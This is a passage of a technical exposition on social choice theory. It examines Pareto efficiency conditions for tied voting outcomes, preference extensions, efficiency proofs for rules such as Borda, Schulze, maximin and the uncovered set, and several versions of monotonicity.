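| b, c, d | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| b | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The set {a, b} fails under all three extensions because everyone prefers {a}. The full set {a, b, c, d} passes even under the Gärdenfors extension. A voter prefers a smaller set only if they rank every alternative in it above every alternative left out. The voters' last choices are d, b and c, so a smaller set that all three prefer would have to leave out all of these and contain only a. The second voter, who ranks cdab, does not prefer {a} to the full set because they rank c and d above a.

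This result is odd because every voter would still gain if b's chance of being the final choice went to a. But changing the set of winners cannot guarantee that transfer. Dropping b may spread its chance over a, c and d, and the first voter prefers b to both c and d. Set efficiency is therefore weaker than exclusion under these extensions.

Under Kelly and Fishburn, set efficiency can be weaker still and allow sets in which every winner is dominated. Suppose P has only its first two voters, who rank abcd and cdab, and the winners are b and d. Then a dominates b, and c dominates d. Under Fishburn, both voters can prefer another set only if they both rank every newcomer above b and d. But the second voter ranks d above a, and the first ranks b above c. The only sets without newcomers are {b} and {d}, and the voters disagree about which is better. So {b, d} is set-efficient under Fishburn, and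 hence under Kelly. It is not set-efficient under Gärdenfors, since both voters prefer {a, d}. To guarantee an undominated winner, set efficiency under Kelly or Fishburn needs presence as a separate condition.

Fishburn and Kelly differ when two voters rank abc and bac and all three alternatives win. Under Fishburn, both voters prefer {a, b} to {a, b, c}. Under Kelly, no set is better for both, because the first voter prefers only {a} to {a, b, c} and the second prefers only {b}.

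### How the tie will be broken

In *Voting with Ties*, Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018) match preference extensions to what voters know about how ties are broken. Kelly's extension fits voters who know nothing about it, or who expect a lottery with unknown probabilities. Fishburn's extension fits voters who know that a chair will break ties but don't know the chair's ranking. Voters who expect a lottery with equal chances can make all of Fishburn's comparisons and more.

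Some of those additional comparisons go beyond exclusion. In *Pareto-efficiency of ordinal multiwinner voting rules*, Lainé, Lang and colleagues (2025) compare committees using a profile with ballots axby, bxay, aybx and byax, which also works for lotteries. No alternative dominates another. An equal lottery between a and b gives each voter their first or third choice, while an equal lottery between x and y gives them their second or fourth. Everyone therefore prefers {a, b} to {x, y}, however strong their preferences are, even though {x, y} satisfies exclusion.

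If the question is only whether the final winner will be undominated, the answer again depends on who breaks the tie:

- If any of the tied alternatives might be picked, by lottery or by an outside chair, only exclusion guarantees an undominated winner.
- If the chair is one of the voters and picks the tied alternative that they rank highest, inclusion is enough. Suppose the chair picks y and x dominates y. By inclusion x was also available, and the chair ranks x above y, so the chair would have picked x.
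- If the tie-breaker can look at all the ballots and discard dominated alternatives, presence is enough. Presence holds exactly when some way of breaking ties gives an efficient single-winner rule.

Presence is not enough when the chair who breaks ties is also a voter. For example, if the winners on P were b and c, and the first voter broke the tie, the final winner would be b.

### Co-winners and shortlists

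Lainé and colleagues distinguish three ways to read a set of alternatives. The group may get all of them together, it may get one chosen by chance, or someone may choose one later. Winners tied for a single post fit the second reading, for which exclusion is the natural requirement, and a shortlist fits the third.

Exclusion is too strict for shortlists. Suppose a hiring panel wants two names, and every member ranks the candidates in the order a, b, c, d. Exclusion allows only a, but b is a sensible second name in case a declines. Brandt and colleagues make a similar point about a rule that adds alternatives in order of Copeland score until the list is long enough. The rule violates exclusion, but they think a different version of efficiency should apply.

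Inclusion suits this case well. With unanimous ballots abcd, it permits {a, b} but forbids {a, d}, even though {a, d} satisfies presence. If a declines, {a, b} leaves b, the best remaining candidate, while {a, d} leaves d, the worst. Inclusion also continues to hold after any further withdrawals, because if x dominates y and y is on the list, x was on it too and is still there unless x has withdrawn.

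If all the chosen alternatives take office together, none of these requirements is enough. Lainé and colleagues say inclusion is very plausible as a necessary condition for an efficient committee, but too weak as a definition.

### Dominated alternatives that lose can still matter

Exclusion prevents a dominated alternative from winning, but its presence can still affect which other alternatives win. In 1973 Fishburn proposed a separate condition, independence from Pareto-dominated alternatives, under which adding a dominated alternative does not change which of the others win.

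*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) gives an example with 30 voters in which the Schulze method violates it. With four alternatives, a wins, because its strongest path to b has strength 18 and b's strongest path back has strength 17. Then a fifth alternative, e, is added, and all 30 voters rank it below d. b beats e by 19 to 11, e beats c by 20 to 10, and c beats a by 19 to 11. This gives b a new path to a of strength 19, and b becomes the only winner.

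Deleting dominated alternatives before applying any rule gives a repaired rule that satisfies both exclusion and Fishburn's condition. If an existing alternative dominates a newcomer, the newcomer is deleted immediately. Anything the newcomer dominates is deleted too, because the existing alternative already dominated it. However, the repaired rule may need the capacities even if the original used only margins.

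### Ballots with ties

When voters may rank alternatives equally, dominance has two meanings. Alternative x strongly dominates y if every voter ranks x above y. It weakly dominates y if nobody ranks y above x and at least one voter ranks x above y. Weak dominance occurs more often, so a rule that excludes weakly dominated alternatives satisfies the stronger axiom. This mismatch in names causes confusion, so it is safest to write out the definition.

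Brandt, Saile and Stricker repeat a small example by Allan Feldman. One voter ranks a first, with b and c tied below it. A second voter ties b and c for first, with a below them. No alternative dominates another. If the first voter now puts b above c, then b weakly dominates c, but does not strongly dominate it because the second voter still ties them. Excluding weakly dominated alternatives therefore eliminates c, but excluding only strongly dominated ones does not.

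One voter out of a large number can have the same effect. Camps and colleagues consider preference-approval voting, in which voters rank the options and also mark those they approve. In their example 61 voters approve all four options, x, y, z and t:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | x and y tied, then z, then t |
| 20 | t, then x and y tied, then z |
| 20 | z, then t, then x and y tied |
| 1 | t, z, x, y |

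All four options have the same approval score and form a majority cycle, so the rule returns them all. Because of the last voter, x weakly dominates y. The result violates exclusion for weak dominance because y wins, but it satisfies inclusion because x wins too.

Weak dominance seems right when a tie means real indifference, because then nobody has a reason to object to x replacing y. When a tie may only mean that the voter had no opinion or stopped ranking, strong dominance is the more cautious choice. The implications among the four requirements also hold for weak dominance if "every voter prefers X" means that no voter finds X worse than Y or incomparable to it, and at least one finds X strictly better.

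Schulze's definition for Fishburn's condition is broader than either. It requires only that every voter rank x at least as high as y, so two alternatives that are tied on every ballot dominate each other. Exclusion can then be impossible to satisfy, because nothing could win if all voters were indifferent among all the alternatives. Inclusion still makes sense, and requires alternatives that are tied on every ballot to win or lose together.

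The capacities show weak dominance as well as strong, because x weakly dominates y when c(x,y) > 0 and c(y,x) = 0. Margins don't show weak dominance, even when the number of voters is known. With three voters, x has a margin of 1 over y if one voter prefers x and two are indifferent, and also if two prefer x and one prefers y, but x weakly dominates y only in the first case.

### The Pareto correspondence

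The Pareto correspondence returns every undominated alternative. On P, it returns a, c and d. A correspondence satisfies exclusion exactly when its winners are always among those of the Pareto correspondence.

Kelly (2019), in *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, shows that when ballots have no ties, the axioms needed to single out the Pareto correspondence depend on the number of alternatives. With two alternatives, exclusion and tops-in are enough. Under tops-in, every alternative that some voter ranks first must win.

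With three alternatives, Kelly adds balancedness. If one voter ranks x immediately above y and another ranks y immediately above x, swapping the two on both ballots must not change the result. This is another form of Preferential Equality, from the discussion of margins. For example, with ballots abc and cba, nobody ranks b first, but b is undominated. Swapping a and b on both ballots gives bac and cab. Tops-in requires b to win there, so by balancedness b must also win on the original ballots.

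With four alternatives, exclusion, tops-in and balancedness do not single out the Pareto correspondence, so another axiom is needed. On the ballots abcd, bdac and cdab, for example, d is undominated but nobody's first choice. Balancedness does not apply because no two alternatives are adjacent on two ballots in opposite orders. A rule could drop d on this profile, agree with the Pareto correspondence on every other profile, and still satisfy all three axioms.

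This rule violates strong monotonicity, which requires that when a winner moves up on a ballot, it still wins and no new alternative becomes a winner. If c moves up one place on the second ballot, the rule returns all four alternatives, so d becomes a winner even though only c has moved up.

Kelly's Theorem 3 states that with exactly four alternatives, exclusion, tops-in, balancedness and strong monotonicity together characterize the Pareto correspondence. Suppose that an undominated alternative w loses, and that some voter ranks x first and w second. The proof reaches a contradiction as follows:

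1. By tops-in, x wins. Since x does not dominate w, another voter ranks w above x.
2. Raise x on that second ballot until it is just below w. By strong monotonicity, w still loses.
3. Swap x and w on both ballots. By balancedness w still loses, but now it is at the top of the first ballot, which contradicts tops-in.

If w is never higher than third, each ballot has at most one alternative below it. Nothing dominates w, so each of the other three alternatives is immediately below w on some ballot. The alternative just above w on one ballot is therefore just below it on another. Swapping w with that alternative on both ballots lifts w to second place on the first, and w still loses. The three steps then apply.

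With five alternatives, two can lie below w, and the theorem fails. In Kelly's counterexample, the ballots are abcde and decab, so a dominates b, d dominates e, and c is undominated. A rule that drops c on this profile and its mirror image, and otherwise returns all undominated alternatives, satisfies all four axioms. It satisfies strong monotonicity because if a or d rises above c on the ballot where it was ranked below c, it then dominates c, so c stays out.

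For five or more alternatives, Kelly replaces strong monotonicity with strong stability. If a winner x drops just below its neighbor y on one ballot, the set of winners may stay the same, lose x, or gain y, but it may not both lose x and gain y. In the counterexample, moving a below b on the first ballot adds both b and c to the winners, which violates the axiom. Strong stability also works for four alternatives, but it is hard to defend as a general requirement. Borda, Copeland and plurality all violate it, because a small drop can make y win instead of x.

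The main objection to the Pareto correspondence is that it eliminates too few alternatives. Kelly agrees that its sets of winners are "often too large", and concludes that any axioms that characterize it must include some undesirable ones. Tops-in is one, since it makes an alternative win if one voter ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last. The problem grows with the electorate. If 20 voters rank four alternatives independently and at random, the chance that any alternative dominates another is less than 12/2²⁰, or about 1 in 87,000. Real voters agree more than that, but a single dissenter prevents dominance. In a large election the Pareto correspondence will usually return every alternative, so exclusion will rarely eliminate any.

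A voting rule may have to be somewhat indecisive to resist manipulation. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer study rules that depend only on the capacities, allow ties on ballots and exclude weakly dominated alternatives. They prove that if no voter can ever gain, in Kelly's sense, by misreporting a ranking, such a rule must always elect at least one of each voter's favorites.

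## Testing a network rule for efficiency

A network rule uses only capacities, so to test its efficiency we have to express Pareto dominance in terms of capacities. Efficiency here means exclusion, the requirement that no winner be dominated. In a profile network with n voters, x dominates y exactly when c(x,y) = n, or equivalently c(y,x) = 0. Most proofs also use how x and y compare with the other alternatives.

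### From Pareto dominance to arc dominance

Alternative x arc-dominates y if c(x,y) ≥ c(y,x) and, for every third alternative z, c(x,z) ≥ c(y,z) and c(z,y) ≥ c(z,x). That is, x does at least as well as y in their direct comparison and against every third alternative.

Pareto dominance implies arc dominance. If every voter ranks x above y, then c(x,y) = n and c(y,x) = 0. For any third alternative z, a voter who ranks y above z also ranks x above z, so c(x,z) ≥ c(y,z). A voter who ranks z above x also ranks z above y, so c(z,y) ≥ c(z,x).

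The converse is false. Suppose there are only two alternatives, x and y, and two of three voters prefer x. Then x arc-dominates y, because 2 ≥ 1 and there is no third alternative to check. But x does not Pareto-dominate y, because one voter prefers y.

Two alternatives can also arc-dominate each other, for example when two voters disagree about x and y and nothing else is on the ballot. A rule cannot reject both, so efficiency in terms of arc dominance takes two forms:

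- Arc inclusion: if x arc-dominates y and y wins, then x wins too.
- Arc exclusion: if x arc-dominates y and c(x,y) > c(y,x), then y loses.

Arc exclusion implies Pareto efficiency, but a rule can be efficient without satisfying it. With two alternatives, arc exclusion requires the rule to elect the majority's choice. The Pareto correspondence is efficient but violates arc exclusion, because it returns both alternatives unless the voters are unanimous.

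In a balanced network, c(z,y) = k − c(y,z) and c(z,x) = k − c(x,z) for the same constant k. The condition c(z,y) ≥ c(z,x) is therefore equivalent to c(x,z) ≥ c(y,z), which makes half of the definition redundant. Ballots without ties produce a balanced network, so comparing the rows for x and y in the capacity table is enough.

In profile P, every voter puts a immediately above b. So a and b have equal capacities against c and against d, and the only strict inequality is c(a,b) = 3 > 0 = c(b,a). Suppose the third voter now swaps a and b. Call the new profile Q:

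- P: abcd, cdab, dabc
- Q: abcd, cdab, dbac

Now c(a,b) = 2 and c(b,a) = 1, and the other capacities are unchanged. Arc exclusion requires a rule to reject b on both profiles, but Pareto efficiency requires this only on P. Several well-known rules elect b on Q, so arc dominance alone cannot prove that they are efficient.

### Rules that satisfy arc exclusion

The proof for Borda's rule compares row sums. If x arc-dominates y, each term c(x,z) in x's row is at least as large as the matching term c(y,z) in y's row. The outdegree of x therefore exceeds that of y by at least c(x,y) − c(y,x). Under Pareto dominance this difference is n, so y cannot have the highest score. In P, the outdegrees of a and b differ by 6 − 3 = 3, which equals the number of voters. The same proof works for net-outdegree, since x's column entries are also no larger than y's.

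Copeland's rule uses only the signs of the margins. When the margins come from ballots, if x arc-dominates y, then x beats every z that y beats and at least ties with every z that y ties with. If x also beats y, then x's score, its wins minus its losses, is strictly higher than y's.

For Kemeny's rule, take a ranking with y on top and exchange x and y. The comparison of x with y now contributes c(x,y) where it used to contribute c(y,x). For each z that was between them, the weight changes by

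c(x,z) − c(y,z) + c(z,y) − c(z,x),

which is at least 0 by arc dominance. No other pair changes its order, except that alternatives below both x and y stay below both. If c(x,y) > c(y,x), the new ranking is heavier, so y was not at the top of a heaviest ranking.

For the flow rule, Bubboloni and Gori use the same exchange of cuts that shows the rule is equivalent to Borda on ballots. Replacing x by y in a smallest cut S from x to y gives a cut T from y to x. The capacity of S minus that of T is c(x,y) − c(y,x), plus the sum of c(x,v) − c(y,v) over every other v outside S, plus the sum of c(u,y) − c(u,x) over every other u inside S.

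By arc dominance, every term is at least 0, so φ(x,y), which equals the capacity of S, is at least the capacity of T. The capacity of T is at least φ(y,x). So x does at least as well as y, and if any term is positive, x does strictly better and y loses.

Bubboloni and Gori list four conditions, any one of which is supposed to guarantee a positive term:

- (a) c(x,y) > c(y,x).
- (b) c(x,z) > c(y,z) for every third z.
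- (c) c(z,y) > c(z,x) for every third z.
- (d) Some third z satisfies both c(x,z) > c(y,z) and c(z,y) > c(z,x).

Condition (a) is sufficient because its term appears for every cut. Condition (d) is sufficient because z gives a positive term whether it is inside or outside S. Conditions (b) and (c) are not sufficient by themselves. Suppose there are three alternatives, with c(x,z) = 2, c(y,z) = c(z,x) = c(z,y) = 1, and no links between x and y. Condition (b) holds, but only one path can go from x through z to y, because only one link runs from z to y. One path can also go from y through z to x, so x and y tie. The smallest cut is S = {x, z}, which leaves no third alternative outside S. Reversing all the arcs and exchanging x and y gives a counterexample to (c).

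This gap doesn't affect efficiency on ballots, because Pareto dominance always implies (a). On any balanced network with at least three alternatives, (b) and (c) each imply (d), so each is sufficient there too.

### Rules that need the unanimous vote

Maximin, Schulze and the arborescence rule all elect b on Q, because all four alternatives tie under each rule. Every arc of the cycle a→b→c→d→a has capacity 2, and no other capacity is higher. The alternatives tie under maximin because the lowest entry in each one's row is 1. They tie under Schulze because the strongest path between any two of them has strength 2. They tie under the arborescence rule because each is the root of a tree of weight 6, the highest possible, formed by removing one arc from the cycle.

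These rules do satisfy arc inclusion, so b can win only in a tie with a. For maximin, every entry in a's row is at least as large as b's lowest entry. For Schulze, suppose x arc-dominates y, and take a strongest path from y to some z. If the path visits x, keep only the part after x. Otherwise replace y by x at the start, which does not weaken the path. So s(x,z) ≥ s(y,z), and the same argument at the other end gives s(z,y) ≥ s(z,x). If y wins, then

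s(x,z) ≥ s(y,z) ≥ s(z,y) ≥ s(z,x),

so x is not behind z. Exchanging both ends of a path from y to x shows that x is not behind y either.

Gori proves arc inclusion for arborescences in a similar way, starting with a heaviest tree rooted at y. If the tree contains the arc y→x, Gori reverses that arc. Otherwise the path from y to x begins with an arc y→v and ends with an arc u→x, and Gori replaces these with x→v and u→y. Either way, the result is a tree rooted at x that is at least as heavy. On Q, the replacement turns b→c→d→a into a→c→d→b, which also has weight 6.

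To reject b on P, the proof has to use the fact that all the voters agree. For maximin, if x dominates y, then c(y,x) = 0, so y scores 0. Some alternative w is undominated, because dominance is transitive and there are finitely many alternatives. For each other alternative, at least one voter ranks w above it, so w scores at least 1 and y loses. The winner need not be x.

For Schulze's rule, suppose x dominates y among n voters. The direct arc gives s(x,y) = n. If s(y,x) were also n, every arc on some path from y to x would be unanimous. Each voter would then rank each alternative on the path above the next and so, by transitivity, rank y above x. But every voter ranks x above y, so s(y,x) ≤ n − 1, and y loses.

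The arborescence proof attaches y below an alternative that dominates it. Let x be an undominated alternative that dominates y, which exists because dominance is transitive. In a heaviest tree rooted at y, the proof replaces the arc z→x that enters x with x→y. Removing z→x leaves two trees, rooted at y and x, and adding x→y joins them into one tree rooted at x. The weight changes by c(x,y) − c(z,x). Since c(x,y) = n, and c(z,x) ≤ n − 1 because nothing dominates x, the new tree is heavier and y loses. On P, replacing d→a with a→b turns the tree b→c→d→a, which has weight 6, into a→b→c→d, which has weight 7.

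This step requires x to be undominated. If z dominates x and x dominates y, a heaviest tree rooted at y might contain z→x with capacity n. Replacing that edge with x→y would then not increase the tree's weight.

That proof works whenever c(x,y) > c(z,x) for every z other than x, meaning that x's victory over y is larger than any defeat x suffers, even if some voters prefer y to x. Gori notes that maximin and Schulze also reject y under this condition, but Copeland may elect it. Suppose x beats y by a margin of 5, y beats z and w, z beats x and w, and w beats x, all by margins of 1. Then y and z each have two wins and one loss, and Copeland elects them both.

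Ranked Pairs, River and Split Cycle are also efficient, for similar reasons. Unanimous arcs cannot form a cycle, and they have the largest possible margin, so Ranked Pairs and River consider them first. Ranked Pairs therefore adds every unanimous arc x→y, so y cannot win. River adds x→y unless y already has an incoming arc, so in either case y cannot be the root. Under Split Cycle, y could win despite losing to x only if a path of unanimous arcs led from y back to x, which is impossible because it would complete a cycle. Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners, so it is also efficient.

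### Ballots with ties

Some of these proofs fail when voters may rank alternatives equally. Suppose a single voter ranks x and w tied for first, with y below them. Then c(x,w) = c(w,x) = 0, so x and w each have a maximin score of 0, the same as y. All three win, although the voter strictly prefers x to y. The maximin proof fails because it relies on an undominated alternative scoring at least 1. The proofs for Schulze and arborescences still work when every voter strictly prefers x to y.

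Weak dominance is a harder test. An alternative x weakly dominates y if nobody ranks y above x and at least one voter ranks x above y. This still implies arc dominance with c(x,y) > c(y,x), so outdegree, net-outdegree, flow and Kemeny never elect weakly dominated alternatives. Schulze and the arborescence rule may elect them. Suppose the first two voters in P instead tie a and b, so that only the third ranks a above b. Then a weakly dominates b, but the paths b→c→d→a and a→c→d→b both have strength 2, and both have weight 6 as trees. Both rules elect all four alternatives, including b.

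### The top cycle can elect a dominated alternative

The top cycle is inefficient even when ballots have no ties. On P, every voter prefers a to b, but the top cycle still contains b because b can reach a through c and d.

P is the smallest example without majority ties. To be in the top cycle, a dominated alternative b needs a path back to the alternative a that dominates it. That path cannot be b→c→a, because a beats everything b beats. It therefore needs at least two alternatives between b and a, for a total of four. A tie can shorten the path. With the two ballots abc and cab, a dominates b, but c ties with both. Only the full set has members that all beat everything outside it, so the top cycle returns all three alternatives.

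The top cycle does satisfy inclusion. If y is in it and x dominates y, then x beats y. Nothing outside the top cycle can beat a member of it, so x is in it too. A chair who is a voter and picks their favorite from the top cycle will therefore never pick b on P, but a lottery over the top cycle might.

In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, Brandt and Lederer regard this drawback as tolerable because Pareto dominance becomes unlikely as the number of voters grows. They add that most real elections have a Condorcet winner, which is undominated and is then the only alternative in the top cycle. This argument is convincing for large elections but less so for small committees, where unanimous preferences between two alternatives are much more common.

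Their theorem concerns rules that depend only on margins and are Fishburn-strategyproof, meaning that no voter can obtain a set they prefer under Fishburn's extension by misreporting their ranking. If such a rule is also neutral, can elect each alternative alone on some profile, and does not change its result when every ballot is copied the same number of times, then it always returns a dominant set, one whose members all beat everything outside it. The only dominant set on P is {a, b, c, d}, so every such rule elects b. A neutral rule based on margins therefore cannot be both efficient and Fishburn-strategyproof if copying the electorate never changes its result.

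A rule can avoid this problem by using capacities. Brandt and Lederer point out that taking the top cycle among only the undominated alternatives satisfies every property in their theorem except dependence on margins alone. This rule returns a, c and d on P. Adding the two opposite ballots abcd and dcba leaves the margins unchanged, but the rule then returns all four alternatives.

### Giving the same rules only the majority digraph

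Whether a network rule is efficient depends on the network it receives. Subtracting 1 from every capacity in Q gives a network with capacity 1 on each arc of P's majority digraph and 0 everywhere else. All the rules in the table return the same winners on this network as on Q, so the last column also shows the winners when a rule receives only the majority digraph of P.

| Rule | Profile network of P | Q, or the majority digraph of P |
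|---|---|---|
| Outdegree (Borda), flow | a | a, d |
| Copeland | a, d | a, d |
| Kemeny | d | d |
| Uncovered set | a, c, d | a, c, d |
| Maximin, Schulze, arborescence | a, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| River, Ranked Pairs (all tie-breaks), Split Cycle | a, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |

Electing b on Q is compatible with efficiency because one voter prefers b to a, but electing b from the majority digraph of P violates efficiency because all three voters in P prefer a to b. These rules could reject b only by using the count c(a,b) = 3, which the majority digraph omits.

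For arborescences, Gori explains this result with a general theorem. On any network whose capacities are all 0 or 1, the rule returns the admissible set, which contains x if x can reach every alternative that can reach x. An arborescence must use an arc of capacity 0 to enter each group of alternatives that cannot be reached from outside. A root inside such a group avoids one of these arcs, and the admissible set consists of the alternatives in these groups. Schulze's rule returns the same set, which is the top cycle when no pair of alternatives ties.

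When pairs tie, the admissible set can be smaller than the top cycle. With ballots abc and cab, the only majority arc is a→b. No arc leads to a or c, so the admissible set is {a, c}, while the top cycle also contains b.

Maximin does worst on the majority digraph. If no pair ties and there is no Condorcet winner, every alternative loses to another, so every row contains a 0 and all alternatives tie. If every voter in P also ranks a new alternative e last, maximin on the digraph elects e along with the rest, while the top cycle excludes it.

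### Which majority-digraph rules are efficient

A rule that uses only the majority digraph is efficient if and only if its winners always belong to the uncovered set, under Richard McKelvey's 1986 definition of covering. By that definition, x covers y if x beats y, x beats everything y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. Without majority ties, the third condition follows from the first two.

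One direction follows from arc dominance. If x Pareto-dominates y, then x beats y and x's margin against every third alternative is at least as large as y's, so x covers y. A rule that chooses only uncovered alternatives is therefore efficient.

For the other direction, suppose a rule elects y on some digraph in which x covers y. We need ballots that produce the same digraph and all rank x above y. They can be built in pairs, much as in McGarvey's construction:

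1. For each arc z→w between two alternatives other than x and y, add one ballot that begins z, w, x, y and then lists the rest. Add another that lists the rest in reverse order and ends x, y, z, w. Both ballots rank z above w and x above y, and they cancel on every other pair.
2. For each third alternative z, add one ballot that begins with x, y and z and another that ends with them, with the rest in opposite orders. Both rank x above y. The position of z on the two ballots is given by the following table.

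| x against z | y against z | Position of z on the two ballots |
|---|---|---|
| wins | wins | below y on both |
| wins | ties | below y on one, between x and y on the other |
| wins | loses | between x and y on both |
| ties | ties | above x on one, below y on the other |
| ties | loses | above x on one, between x and y on the other |
| loses | loses | above x on both |

Covering permits only these six cases, so the construction always works. (If x and y are the only alternatives, one ballot xy is enough.) The digraph is the same as before, so the rule still elects y. But x now dominates y, so the rule is inefficient.

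For x = a and y = b in P's digraph, the arc c→d gives the ballots cdab and abcd. Since c loses to both a and b, it gives the ballots abcd and dabc. Since d beats both a and b, it gives the ballots dabc and cdab. These six ballots are two copies of P.

For every majority digraph, some profile that induces it has exactly the covered alternatives as its Pareto-dominated ones. The uncovered set is therefore the largest efficient rule that uses only the majority digraph, meaning that every other such rule chooses only uncovered alternatives.

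Efficiency is thus much more demanding for rules that use less information. A Condorcet winner covers every other alternative, so every efficient majority-digraph rule must be Condorcet-consistent. Borda's rule is efficient without being Condorcet-consistent. In the earlier profile with three ballots abc and two ballots bca, the Condorcet winner a covers b, but Borda elects b. This is still efficient because two voters prefer b to a. The digraph alone does not rule out that all the voters prefer a to b.

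The flow rule passes the test when applied to the majority digraph, even with ties. Gori showed in 2023 that the rule rejects y whenever some x satisfies the three covering conditions above. This is condition (a) of the cut proof, applied to capacities of 0 and 1.

When pairs can tie, whether the rule is efficient depends on how covering is defined. Miller's *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006) collects many versions. Dropping McKelvey's second or third condition makes covering easier, so fewer alternatives remain uncovered and the rule is still efficient. Making covering harder can let dominated alternatives win. For example, a definition could say that x covers y only if x beats everything that y beats or ties with. With ballots abc and cab, a and b both tie with c, so a does not cover b, and b remains uncovered even though a dominates it.

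### A counterpart for margins

Bubboloni and Gori note that Bhaskar Dutta and Jean-François Laslier extended the uncovered set to margins in 1999. In their version, x covers y if x has a positive margin over y and, for every other alternative z, x's margin over z is at least as large as y's. On a profile network this is arc dominance with c(x,y) > c(y,x). A rule that always chooses from the weighted uncovered set therefore satisfies arc exclusion and is efficient.

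Weighted covering implies ordinary covering, so the weighted uncovered set contains the ordinary one and can be larger. In the profile with three ballots abc and two ballots bca, a beats c by 1 and b beats c by 5, so a does not cover b in the weighted sense, and b stays in the weighted uncovered set. Borda's winners are always in the weighted uncovered set, even when they are outside the ordinary one.

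However, the weighted uncovered set does not give an exact test of efficiency. On Q, a covers b in the weighted sense, but maximin, Schulze and the arborescence rule all elect b and are efficient. To work here, the proof of the converse for digraphs would need ballots with the same margins as Q in which every voter prefers a to b. The number of voters would then equal a's margin over b, which is 1, and one voter cannot produce a majority cycle.

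This argument leads to the exact test for margins. If x dominates y, x's margin over y equals the number of voters, and no other margin can be larger. So let n be the largest margin in the table, and suppose it is positive:

- If n ballots can produce the table, an efficient rule must reject every alternative that loses to another by n, because in that profile the defeat is unanimous.
- If n ballots cannot produce the table, then no profile with these margins contains a dominated alternative, and efficiency rules out nothing.

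When all the margins are 0, efficiency also rules out nothing. The largest efficient rule based on margins rejects only the alternatives that this test requires it to reject. In P, the largest margin is 3 and there are three ballots, so the rule rejects only b. In Q, the largest margin is 1, but one ballot cannot produce Q's margins, so the rule returns all four alternatives.

This test is harder to apply than weighted covering. Debord's parity condition guarantees that some number of ballots produces a given table, but this test requires exactly n ballots. The earlier cycle with three margins of 3 can come from nine ballots but not from three.

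The difficulty disappears for rules that use capacities, and the largest efficient rule among them is the Pareto correspondence. To show that such a rule is not efficient, it is enough to find one profile in which it elects some y with c(y,x) = 0 for some x.

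## Choosing a version of monotonicity when several alternatives win

A single-winner rule is monotonic if a winner that improves still wins. For correspondences, a useful version of monotonicity has to cover tied winners as well as sole winners. If it required only that a sole winner that improves remain the sole winner, it would be too easy to satisfy. For example, instant runoff is not monotonic, but suppose we change it so that the last alternative eliminated also wins on every profile. The new rule never has a sole winner, so it satisfies the condition automatically.

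### Three versions and their order

Let W be the set of winners on some profile. Suppose x is in W and then improves on at least one ballot. Let W′ be the new set of winners. The three versions are:

- Winner-stays monotonicity: x is in W′.
- No-new-winners monotonicity: x is in W′, and W′ ⊆ W.
- Positive responsiveness: W′ = {x}.

Positive responsiveness implies no-new-winners, because x was already in W. No-new-winners in turn implies winner-stays. For a single-winner rule all three conditions are equivalent, since W = {x} and W′ has only one member.

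To prove that a rule satisfies any of these versions of monotonicity, we only need to check swaps in which x changes places with the alternative immediately above it on one ballot, because every improvement is a series of such swaps. Under no-new-winners, the set of winners can shrink at each swap but never gain a member. Under positive responsiveness, x becomes the only winner after the first swap and remains the only winner after later ones.

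Borda's rule is positively responsive. Each swap that raises x one place gives x one more point and takes one from the alternative x passes, so x moves ahead of everything it was tied with.

Maximin satisfies no-new-winners but not positive responsiveness. When a winner x improves, no number in its row of the capacity table falls and no number in any other row rises. So x keeps the highest score, and anything tied with x afterwards was tied with it before. Positive responsiveness fails on profile P, where a, c and d tie with a score of 1. If the third voter changes dabc to dacb, c(c,b) rises from 1 to 2, but c's lowest entry is still c(c,a) = 1, so all three alternatives still win.

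The uncovered set separates winner-stays from no-new-winners. On profile Q, a covers b. Now the third voter moves c above a:

- Q: abcd, cdab, dbac. Winners a, c, d.
- After the swap: abcd, cdab, dbca. Winners b, c, d.

The swap makes c beat a by 2 to 1 and changes no other majority. Since b beats c and a no longer does, a no longer covers b. The only alternative a still beats is b, and d beats both a and b, so d covers a. c remains a winner, but b becomes a winner although no voter moved b.

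When no pair ties, the uncovered set always satisfies winner-stays. The uncovered alternatives are those that can reach every other alternative in at most two steps. Improving x can only add arcs out of x and remove arcs into x. The paths from x to other alternatives don't use arcs into x, so they remain and x stays uncovered.

If a rule satisfies winner-stays and a winner x moves above y in a swap, only a third alternative can become a new winner, as in the example above. Undoing the swap improves y, so if y wins after the swap, it must also have won before. Winner-stays and no-new-winners therefore coincide when there are only two alternatives. Positive responsiveness is stronger even then. For example, a rule that elects every alternative with at least a third of the vote satisfies the other two conditions, but with nine voters it elects both alternatives at 5 to 4 and again at 6 to 3,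 so the extra vote does not make the leader the only winner.

### Different names, and different forms of positive responsiveness

Authors who write only "monotonicity" often mean winner-stays. *Split Cycle* (2020) defines it that way. *The Schulze Method of Voting* also requires that a sole winner remain the sole winner, but the two requirements together do not imply no-new-winners. When no pair ties, the uncovered set meets both requirements and still admits b as a new winner. It meets the second because a sole uncovered alternative is then a Condorcet winner and remains one if it improves.

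Bezalel Peleg proposed no-new-winners in 1981. Kelly calls it strong monotonicity and equates it with Moulin's 1983 correspondence monotonicity. Other authors use "strong monotonicity" for Maskin monotonicity, which also lets other alternatives move. A theorem about "strongly monotonic" rules may therefore concern either condition.

Positive responsiveness comes from Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which states that with two alternatives, majority rule is the only anonymous, neutral and positively responsive correspondence. With two alternatives and no ties on ballots, an alternative can only improve by moving from last to first, but with more alternatives an author must decide how large an improvement should break a tie. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) contrasts two answers. Under Salvador Barberà's 1977 definition, a winner that moves up at all on a ballot becomes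 the only winner. The paper's own condition, weak positive responsiveness, requires this only when a voter moves the winner from the bottom of a ballot to the top.

Maximin fails Barberà's version on P but satisfies the weak version. When one voter moves a winner from last to first, every entry in the winner's row rises by 1, so its score rises and it wins alone. Copeland's rule fails even the weak version. With nine voters, three for each ballot of the Condorcet cycle abc, bca, cab, it returns all three alternatives. If one voter changes bca to abc, a moves from last to first, but c still beats a by 5 to 4 and the other two majorities keep their direction, so the rule returns all three again.

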